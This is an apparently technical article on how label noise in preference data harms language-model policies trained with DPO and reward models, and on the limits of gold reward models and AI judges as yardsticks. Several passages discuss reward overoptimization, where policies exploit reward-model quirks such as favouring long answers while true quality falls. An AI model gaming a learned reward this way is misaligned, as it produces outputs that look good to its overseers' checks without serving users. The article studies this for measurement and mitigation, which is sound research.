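# Measuring policy damage in label-noise experiments with gold rewards and AI judges

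## What a label-noise experiment measures

A label-noise experiment tests how much worse a language model becomes when some of the judgments in its training data are wrong. Researchers take a set of judgments about which of two answers is better, reverse a known share of them, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the unaltered set. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, gathered published estimates for data already in use and put the share of wrong judgments at roughly 20 to 40%. Judgments are expensive to collect, so a developer who knows how much these errors harm a model can better decide whether to pay for more accurate annotators.

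### Preference pairs and how a model learns from them

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response. A person or another model may supply the label. The policy is the language model being trained, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually fine-tune it on example responses first so that it answers prompts sensibly, which produces the starting model for preference training.

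Most of the theory rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r*(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When the scores are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. The annotator picks A 73% of the time if its score is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the hidden score "latent and inaccessible". Researchers see the labels and have to infer the scores from them.

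There are two common ways to do that. In the older one, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a score, so that the formula above makes the observed labels as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate network. Suppose the aim is the highest reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. That problem has an exact solution, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

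π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a score gap in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

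d = β · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the response that the label marks as better and y_l the other one. DPO minimises −log σ(d) over all the pairs. In effect it raises the probability of the winner, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the loser.

A reversed label swaps y_w and y_l, so the pair trains the policy in the wrong direction. Liang and colleagues point out that the weighting of pairs makes this worse. Each pair has weight σ(−d), which grows as the policy's ranking contradicts the label more strongly. Once the policy has learned roughly the right preferences, it contradicts the reversed labels most, so those pairs get the largest weights.

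### The experiment, step by step

Gao and colleagues described a full version of this procedure in 2024. They fine-tuned one copy of a small model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and another to continue helpful dialogues. They sampled eight responses per prompt from each model and grouped them at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a gold reward model, a larger network whose scores they treated as the truth. They then flipped the labels at rates from 5 to 50%, trained DPO policies at each rate, and sampled a response from each policy to a set of test prompts. The gold model scored these responses and the starting model's. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response scored higher, and the main result is a plot of win rate against flip rate.

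A current version of the experiment starts from existing labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by a language model, and reversed 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set for two passes through the data and generated responses to 2,000 prompts. An AI judge, another reward model, compared each response with one from a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO scored 50.0, 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5% as the flip rate rose from 0 to 30%.

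Some experiments measure damage without generating any responses. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) set aside 10% of their pairs and counted how often the trained model ranked the two given responses correctly. This takes less compute and needs no judge. But a model can rank given responses correctly and still write poor ones, so ranking accuracy and response quality may fall at different rates as label noise increases.

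### Policy damage

Write Q(π) for the true quality of a policy, the average hidden score of its responses over the prompts that matter. Write π_ε for the policy trained with a share ε of the labels reversed. Policy damage is then

D(ε) = Q(π_0) − Q(π_ε)

with the same pairs, the same starting model and the same training on both sides. Note that π_0 is the policy from the unflipped labels. The starting model has had no preference training and plays no part in the definition. D(0) is zero by construction.

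Nobody observes Q, because its definition depends on the gold reward, which Gao and colleagues describe as usually inaccessible. Every published figure is therefore a substitute for D, and it depends on four choices.

The yardstick stands in for the hidden score. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model and Luo and colleagues used an AI judge, and either may favor things that people do not. The comparison model sets the baseline for the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on 45% noise still beat the starting model on more than half of the test prompts, and the researchers concluded that preference training is worthwhile even with very bad labels. That may well be right, but the result compares π_0.45 with the starting model, and D(0.45) could still be large.

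Training length and the number of runs vary just as much. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained for one epoch, while Luo and colleagues, who adopted their recipe, trained for two. Cho and colleagues' main results come from a single run per setting, Luo and colleagues averaged three runs, and Gao and colleagues repeated theirs five to ten times. The drop from 50.0 to 34.5 is therefore 15.5 points in win rate, according to one judge, against one opponent, after two epochs, averaged over three runs. Drawing a conclusion about Q from that drop requires an argument about each of these conditions.

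### Which labels to reverse

The simplest and most common method reverses each pair's label with the same probability ε. Luo and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used this method, and *CompassDPO* (2026) applies it to a dataset of safety judgments at rates up to 30%.

Random flips pull the average preference toward an even split. If annotators would prefer A 90% of the time, then after 20% random flips the labels favour A only 74% of the time, so the lean toward A shrinks from 40 points above an even split to 24. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies the lean by 1 − 2ε, an effect called attenuation. Liang and colleagues proved that the best possible DPO solution on such data reproduces the shrunken probability. The ranking of the two responses stays the same as long as ε is below one half, though the model has a weaker signal to learn it from.

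Real annotators may also err more in one direction, such as toward whichever response they read first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such one-sided noise has the same effect on the expected loss as symmetric noise, because the order of two responses in a pair is arbitrary. If annotators mislabel 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, and the order is random, any given pair has a 20% chance of a wrong label.

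People also make more mistakes on close calls, and the second kind of noise imitates this. Gao and colleagues' version returns the correct label with probability σ((r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l))/γ), where y_w is the better response and y_l the worse. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature γ, and a higher γ means more errors. On the Reddit data they needed γ = 0.9 to reach an overall noise rate of 20%. That setting reverses the labels of 36% of pairs with a score gap of 0.5, but only about 3% of pairs with a gap of 3. Random flips at the same overall rate would reverse 20% of both.

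For the third kind, the researcher adds an independent error from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation δ to each response's score and labels the pair by the corrupted scores. The difference between two such errors has mean zero and variance 2δ², so a pair with true gap Δ is reversed with probability Φ(−Δ/(√2·δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gao and colleagues meant this noise to represent a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly. It understates the problem with such a model because independent errors leave out systematic mistakes, such as always overrating long answers.

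Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm among the three kinds of noise at equal rates, and concluded that harm depends on the rate of noise rather than the kind. However, discarding pairs with small score gaps helped against the second and third kinds but not against random flips, which are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones.

Later work gives a reason to limit the conclusion to those three. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues compared random flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, the angle between the preference direction that DPO learned and the true one was 0.38 under random flips and 0.59 under the feature-tied ones. With correct labels, the angle was about 0.15 in both designs, so the difference comes from the flips. A language model is very different from a linear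 simulation, but it is plausible that random errors partly cancel there too, while errors that share a cause add up.

### The noise already in the clean labels

The flip rate ε includes only the labels the researcher reversed. The "clean" labels came from annotators and contained errors before the experiment began.

How many labels are wrong depends partly on what counts as an error. Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it favours the response with the lower gold reward. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues draw the clean label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so a clean label can favour the lower-scoring response, and they count only a reversal of that draw as noise. When the two scores differ by 1, 27% of the labels that are clean by the second definition are noisy by the first. Two papers that both report 20% noise may therefore have different proportions of labels that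 disagree with the gold reward.

Measured label-noise rates vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable labelling errors, over five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness) and 47.8% of SHP, another human-labelled set. These figures are rough because Pan and colleagues work with single rated responses, whereas DPO uses pairs. A low rate may also only mean that the labels are consistent, so labels from a language model with a steady bias would look very clean. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25 to 30% for HH-RLHF and chose a different dataset for their own experiments because of it.

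*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. The inconsistency is therefore not limited to a few careless raters.

The most direct evidence comes from *RLTHF* (2025), which reversed human labels to improve them. It trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed those that disagreed with the model's predictions, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data. DPO on the altered labels beat DPO on the originals, by 55.7 to 51.0 on HH-RLHF and by 60.2 to 59.4 on TL;DR. Some of the gain may come from labels that are easier to learn rather than more accurate, since a single model determined which to change. Still, *RLTHF* then used the altered labels as its ground truth, so it counted as errors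 a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels that another laboratory would call clean.

For random flips, the effect on the plot is a matter of arithmetic. Let ν be the share of labels that are wrong at the outset. A deliberate flip spoils a correct label but repairs a wrong one, so the share of wrong labels after flipping is

ν(1 − ε) + (1 − ν)ε = ν + ε(1 − 2ν)

| Wrong at the outset (ν) | ε = 0 | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 30% |
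|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% |

On a dataset with 25% errors, a plot whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 30% really covers the range from 25 to 40%. One deliberate flip in four corrects a mistake. The total loss relative to a policy π_c trained on truly correct labels splits in two:

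Q(π_c) − Q(π_ε) = [Q(π_c) − Q(π_0)] + D(ε)

and the experiment measures only the second part.

Hidden errors can make D(ε) understate or overstate the effect of noise. They compress the noise axis, which flattens the curve. They also raise the total noise, and Gao and colleagues found that the curve is steeper at higher noise levels. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, while above 40% they lowered it by 20 to 30. Without an estimate of ν, we can't tell which effect is larger.

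Gao and colleagues avoided the problem in one sense, because their gold reward model labelled every pair, so at ε = 0 each label agrees with it by definition. But they had trained that gold model on the original human preference pairs, including any errors in them.

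## Gold reward models as the yardstick

In the usual gold set-up, one reward model serves as the ground truth. It labels the training pairs and later scores the policies trained on them, so researchers can run the experiment without collecting new human judgments.

### Where the set-up comes from

Gold reward models were first used to study a different problem, overoptimization, the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (Leo Gao, the first author, is a different person from Yang Gao, who led the 2024 label-noise study.) Using human judges would have taken a very large number of judgments, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT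 project as the "gold" judge. They had it compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Each proxy stands in for the reward model that a developer would train on human labels. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

This first version had no label noise. The response with the higher gold score always won the comparison. The researchers had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, but this gave noisier results.

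Coste et al. (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label noise to the gold-reward setup. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their largest proxy 1.3 billion, a gap they justify by arguing that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. They reversed 25% of the labels, citing typical agreement rates of 60 to 75% between human annotators. But a disagreement rate is different from an error rate. If two annotators each err independently on 25% of pairs, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Under the same assumption, 75% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. A 25% flip rate is therefore near the noisy end of the range they cite.

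Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models and tried several ways of combining their scores. When they drew many responses and kept the one with the highest combined score, averaging the five scores prevented overoptimization with clean labels but failed when 25% of the labels were flipped. Taking the lowest of the five scores worked in both cases.

The set-up is still in use, with larger models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. In one version the labels always follow the gold score. In the other, each label is drawn at random, with probabilities given by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the score gap, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the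 square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, and this relationship fitted both versions well. The good fit means that the two curves have a similar shape, but it doesn't measure the distance between them, which is the policy damage.

### The argument for a gold model

The case for using a gold model in a label-noise experiment has five steps:

1. The gold model's ranking of two responses is correct by definition.
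2. The researcher can therefore check every training label and knows how many are wrong.
3. The same model scores the trained policies, so the evaluation has no judge error.
4. The policies differ only in their labels, so a gap in gold score between them is policy damage.
5. The damage would be similar if people were the judges.

Label-noise experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, but the model learned them from human preference pairs, and such models make mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published error rates for reward models used as labellers: 21.3 to 27% on TL;DR (the Reddit summaries), 26.3% on SHP, and 34.8% on WebGPT's question-answering data. Their own gold model is a reward model trained on TL;DR. It may be better than those models, but it very likely makes some errors too.

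The claim that the researcher knows every wrong label holds exactly for random flips, where the researcher chooses how many labels to flip. To make noise fall mostly on close calls, Gao, Alon and Metzler had to adjust a temperature until the error rate reached its target on a sample of 1,000 examples. With a sample of that size, a setting meant to give 20% noise could easily give 18% or 22%. This error matters little at low noise and more where the curve is steep.

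The claim about judge error is true in a narrow sense, because the gold model always gives the same response the same score. But whether a high gold score means a good response depends on whether the gold model learned the right thing, and training on its labels changes which responses it scores. This matters most for the last step of the argument, which is about people.

### Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment

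The main source of numbers for this set-up is the 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler. They fine-tuned a separate gold model for each of their two tasks, starting from T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model about fourteen times the size of the T5-Large policy. They used the same gold model to label the training pairs and to judge whether each trained policy had beaten the starting model. They plotted 95% confidence intervals over their repeated runs.

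The win rate fell slowly while label noise was below 30% and steeply once it passed 40%. At 50% noise, where the labels carry no information, the win rate was below half, so training on them made the model slightly worse.

They also tried to limit the damage by raising β, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and by increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both generally failed to help and sometimes hurt. The filter on score gaps did help against noise on close calls. They computed a confidence σ(gap) for each pair from its gold-score gap and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data and still gave consistent improvements.

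However, that filter used the gold model's scores. A confidence of at least 0.8 means a score gap of at least 1.39. At the temperature that produces 20% noise on the Reddit data, pairs with such a gap have at most an 18% chance of a wrong label, while pairs with nearly equal scores have almost a 50% chance. A developer who had the true scores could correct the labels instead of filtering. Without those scores, the developer would have to estimate the gaps from noisy data and would probably see a smaller gain.

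### "Ten points of noise, thirty points of win rate"

According to the abstract of the 2024 study, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points, which is the top of the 20-to-30-point range that the researchers found above 40% noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to motivate a new training method, but describes it as a 10% increase in flips that can cause a 30% decrease in performance. This description leaves out the noise range and replaces percentage points with percentages. A 10% increase on a flip rate of 20% would be an increase of two points.

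A 30-point drop in win rate for every ten points of label noise cannot be a general rule. At that rate, 30% noise would reduce even a policy that won on every prompt to a 10% win rate, but the policies in the study were still above 50% at 45% noise. The curve steepens at high noise partly because of how win rates work, and partly because the preference signal disappears as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%.

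Other experiments found much smaller losses at ordinary noise levels. Liang and colleagues (2024) reported that DPO lost at most 14.4 points of win rate under 20% added noise. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that DPO's win rate fell from 43.8% to 36.2% when they reversed 30% of the labels. Luo and colleagues (2026) found a slightly steeper decline over the same range.

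| Experiment | Flip rates | Loss of win rate per ten points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | 0 to 30% | under 10 |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | above 40% | 20 to 30 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0 to 20% | up to 7.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0 to 30% | 2.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0 to 30% | 5.2 |

The rows use different judges and different opponents, so the differences between them mean little. But no result below 30% noise comes near 30 points. The steep end matters for a dataset that already has 40% wrong labels, where a few extra errors could do a lot of damage.

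### When one model supplies both the labels and the scores

In the gold set-up, labels with no noise are unrealistically clean because each is a fixed function of the two responses. Human labels aren't, and the temperatures in the 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler give a rough idea of the difference. At a temperature of 1, labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the gold model's scores imply. On the Reddit data, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. On the dialogue data, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. If the gold model's probabilities matched how people choose, people would contradict its ranking on slightly more than 20% of the Reddit pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs, before anyone reversed a label on purpose.

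Human-labelled datasets are therefore unlikely to be at the left end of the curve, where noise is 0%. The total loss from 0% to some higher rate exaggerates what a developer could recover by hiring more careful annotators, because they would still disagree on close calls. But the gentle slope at the left end may understate the damage from extra errors in human data.

**The gold model's mistakes count as quality.** Let Q(π) again be the true quality of a policy, and let B(π) be the average amount by which the gold model overrates its responses. The average gold score is then Q(π) + B(π), and the measured damage is

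[Q(π_0) + B(π_0)] − [Q(π_ε) + B(π_ε)] = D(ε) + [B(π_0) − B(π_ε)]

The measurement is right only if the gold model overrates both policies equally, which is a strong assumption when the policies have learned from its labels. For example, the gold model might score long answers too highly. This is a realistic fault, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention optimised policies that wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. A policy trained on clean gold labels would then learn to write good answers and also long ones, and the gold model would reward both.

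The numbers below are invented to show the two ways this can go.

| | True gain over the starting model | Unearned credit for length | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Noisy labels, both lessons weakened | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Noisy labels, policy relies more on length | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

In the second row the true damage is 0.4 and the measured damage is 0.6. The noise made the policy's answers worse, but it also reduced the gold reward the policy earned for things other than quality, and the experiment counts both as harm. In the third row the true damage is 0.6 and the measured damage is only 0.4. Here the noise made subtle differences in quality hard to learn, so the policy relied on length, which is easy to learn and which the gold model rewards. Overstated damage seems more likely with random flips, which weaken every signal in the labels by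 the same factor. Understated damage is plausible when the noise falls on close calls, if the pairs with large score gaps differ mostly in length.

**Human disagreement disappears or becomes error.** If the gold model is the truth, an annotator who disagrees with it is wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences about the behaviour of a simulated robot hand with a fixed reward function for the same tasks. The human labels contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another, and the paper treats these figures as the noise in the human data. But random guessing would contradict the reward on only 50% of pairs, so it seems at least as likely that the annotators were judging something the reward function leaves out.

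Replacing varied human judgments with one consistent model can also hide failures. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator that uses language models in place of annotators, found that human labels led to overoptimization, as did simulated labels with flips and 13 annotators, but labels from a single plain GPT-4 prompt didn't. Label noise alone seemed enough to bring overoptimization back. Noise can't be the only cause, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, though their proxies were much smaller than the gold model. Plausibly, overoptimization depends on how easily the learner can reproduce the labels, and both noise and a large gold model make that harder.

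### Average gold score and share of prompts won

Researchers can use the same gold scores to report either how much higher the policy scores on average or the share of prompts on which it scores higher. Gao, Alon and Metzler reported the share, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the average.

Win rate and average gain in gold reward can disagree badly. Suppose a clean-label policy beats the starting model by 2 units on 90 of 100 prompts and loses by 1 unit on the other 10, for an average gain of 1.7. If a noisy-label policy wins on the same 90 prompts by only 1 unit and still loses the other 10 by 1 unit, its average gain is 0.8. The noise has removed more than half of the gain, but the win rate is 90% for both policies. The reverse can happen when margins are small. If a policy wins or loses every prompt by 0.1 units and noise cuts its wins from 60 to 40, the win rate drops by 20 points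 but the average gain drops by only 0.04.

Since policy damage is a difference in average quality, the average gold score matches the definition more closely. But a few responses with extreme scores can dominate the average, and the gold model is least reliable on responses unlike its training data. The scale of the scores is also arbitrary. Kim and colleagues report that DPO's average reward fell from 877 to 729 under 30% flips, a 17% drop, but adding a constant to every score would change that percentage without changing any ranking. To fix the scale, Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the starting policy's average to zero and divided by the standard deviation of the gold scores, and Aouad and colleagues use a similar scale. Damage in standard deviations can at least be compared across noise levels.

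Accuracy on held-out pairs has a related problem because it also counts every pair equally. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two versions of a training method that uses the strength of each preference. The version with the best accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline, got more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. The other version was less accurate but produced better responses.

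Kim and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test on real policies. They used one reward model, Eurus 7B, both to define the correct labels and to compute the average score of the trained policies. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a language model that played no part in the labelling, compare each response with the preferred one in the dataset. With clean labels, DPO ranked second of five methods by GPT-4o-mini's comparisons and fourth by Eurus score. One of their own variants ranked first by Eurus score and third by GPT-4o-mini's comparisons. At 30% flips, the top three methods were the same on both measures. The measures differ in both the judge and the way results are summarized, so we can't tell which caused the difference in rankings, but Eurus scores alone would have led to a different conclusion about clean data.

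In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model to write scoring formulas that decide which mothers in a maternal health programme should get a phone call from a health worker. Human-written formulas served as the truth. When they reversed 30% of the labels, DPO's average score under the human-written formulas rose from 5,465 to 5,707, but its win rate according to GPT-4o-mini fell from 15.4% to 13.8%. The flips therefore improved the policy on one yardstick and damaged it on the other, though the fall in win rate is small and could be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels, which came from a language model, were already very noisy, and that the extra noise may have kept the policy from fitting accidental patterns in them.

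### What a fixed truth is good for

The best argument for using a gold reward model is that a controlled experiment needs a fixed standard. With fresh human judgments instead, researchers could not tell a wrong label from an honest difference of opinion, so they could not set the noise rate. Human scoring would also be impossible at the scale of these experiments. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their models on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, which is more than a million responses to score.

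There is some evidence that rankings obtained this way carry over to people. *AlpacaFarm* uses the same underlying preferences for its training labels and its evaluation, and reports that its simulated ranking of training methods held up in an end-to-end check against human feedback. This supports using a fixed truth to compare how well methods resist noise, at least when the methods differ by a lot. It doesn't establish how much the noise would reduce quality as judged by people, and two simulations that rank the methods the same way can disagree widely about that.

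Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged this limit in 2022. Their set-up measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which can arise when annotators choose responses that only appear to match their intent. They also warned that results might not transfer because reward models tend to be correlated with one another. The gold model and the proxy are both fine-tuned language models, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share. In the 2024 study, the gold model and the policy were two sizes of model from the same T5 family. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues still list tests with human preferences as future work.

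A partial remedy is to keep the gold model for the labels, which need a known truth, and score the policies with a model trained on different data. The flip rate stays exact, and policies no longer score higher for learning the gold model's quirks, except those the two models share. However, the evaluation again contains judge error.

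## Training length and the size of the damage

Even if policy quality were measured perfectly, the damage found would depend on how long the policy had trained. Flipped labels weaken the preferences a policy learns, which slows its improvement. They also put errors into the learned reward, and those errors do more harm the longer the policy trains on it. A short experiment therefore mostly captures the slower learning, and a longer one may capture the harm from these errors.

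### How random flips weaken a preference

Let p be the probability that a clean label favours response A over response B. After random flips at rate ε, a label favours A if it did so originally and stayed the same, or if it favoured B and the researcher reversed it:

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which is where the attenuation factor comes from.

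Reward models and DPO learn score gaps rather than probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example, where 20% flips took p from 0.9 to 0.74, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so the gap that best fits the labels is less than half its former size. Other preferences shrink by different amounts:

| Clean p | Log-odds | p after 20% flips | Log-odds after flips | Share of log-odds kept |
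|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

Label flips shrink the best-fitting gap between two responses most when the preference is clearest. When 20% of labels are flipped, no label probability can exceed 0.8, so the gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however bad the worse response is.

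A policy trained on smaller reward gaps changes less. The exact solution to the training problem depends on the reward only through r/β, so halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty β. A researcher could undo some of this by lowering β when the labels are noisy. *AlpacaFarm* notes that the right penalty depends on the scale of the learned reward. If an experiment keeps β fixed at every flip rate, part of the damage it measures may come from a badly tuned β. Raising β generally didn't help in Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, perhaps because the flips had already reduced how much the policy changed.

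### Why reward-model accuracy barely moves

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so attenuation alone doesn't change it.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with a share of the labels flipped. At a 30% flip rate, the models kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy. Their scores on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, were also fairly stable up to about that rate. But the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the attenuation formula implies.

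Reporting accuracy as a share of the peak makes the losses look small, because guessing already gets 50% of pairs right. If a model peaks at 70% accuracy and keeps 95% of that, it scores 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it scores about 55% and has lost about three quarters. The 79% figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, so at least one of these reward models was probably not robust at all.

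The amount of data also matters. Flipping a fraction ε of labels multiplies the signal in each label by 1 − 2ε but leaves the randomness about the same or slightly higher, so estimating a weak preference equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset can make up for 20% flips more easily than for 40%, which is one reason accuracy tends to hold for a while and then fall quickly as the flip rate rises.

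*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models that learn from graded labels, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). To add noise, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with random draws from all seven levels. A random draw can favor the same response as the original label, so replacing 25% of the labels adds much less noise than flipping 25%. Replacing a share c multiplies the average label by 1 − c, as flipping a share c/2 would.

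| Labels replaced | Flip rate with the same attenuation | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25%, the share of wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench rose by a quarter, from 15.7 to 19.6%. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, a second public test, but not on RewardBench. They also tried moving every label up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Accuracy on RewardBench was then 84.6%, about the same as with clean labels.

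### Accuracy and policy quality

These accuracy figures don't show that a policy trained with the reward model would be unharmed. Both studies tested reward models on fixed pairs of responses, whereas a policy in training produces new responses and moves toward whichever ones score highest. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of response, the mistake may affect only a few test pairs but a large share of what the policy eventually writes. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorise wrong labels and that policy training then amplifies the errors. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on overoptimization that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee a better-aligned policy.

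Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF at label-flip rates from 0 to 50%, and measured accuracy, score gaps and the effect on selected responses. At 10% flips, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and it stayed above 61% up to 30% flips. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

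The attenuation formula predicts that the gap halves at a flip rate of 25% for weak preferences and at a lower rate for strong ones. The smaller model's results match this prediction, but the larger model kept more than half its gap at higher flip rates than a perfect fit to the label probabilities would allow. The larger model may not have reached such a fit, or the estimate may be off, since it comes from three runs.

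Wu then had a separate language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick a response, and scored the picks with the clean-label reward model. The gain from picking shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. But every reward model's own score, even at 50%, kept rising as the model had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

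Wu's test probably overstates the damage from noise, because it used the clean-label model as the judge and so has the same bias as other gold set-ups. Still, the result at 50% noise doesn't depend on a perfect judge, because a reward model can't learn which responses are better from labels that carry no information.

The gap between accuracy and policy quality also appears outside language tasks. *ResponseRank* (2025) compared a new way of training reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry method on simulated movement tasks. The differences in accuracy were small and mostly within the confidence intervals, but policies trained on the new reward models performed better. The paper suggests this is because the new models gave a more useful reward signal during training, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

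### How noisy labels lead to overoptimization

Overoptimization can make a policy worse than it was earlier in training, whereas attenuation would only slow its improvement. The clearest evidence that label noise contributes to overoptimization comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2023), both of which optimized against a learned reward.

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The starting model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights never change, and a larger n means more optimisation. The distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence, has a simple formula:

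KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL divergence is the log-ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. Best-of-n gives a KL of 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,024 and 8.4 at n = 12,500.

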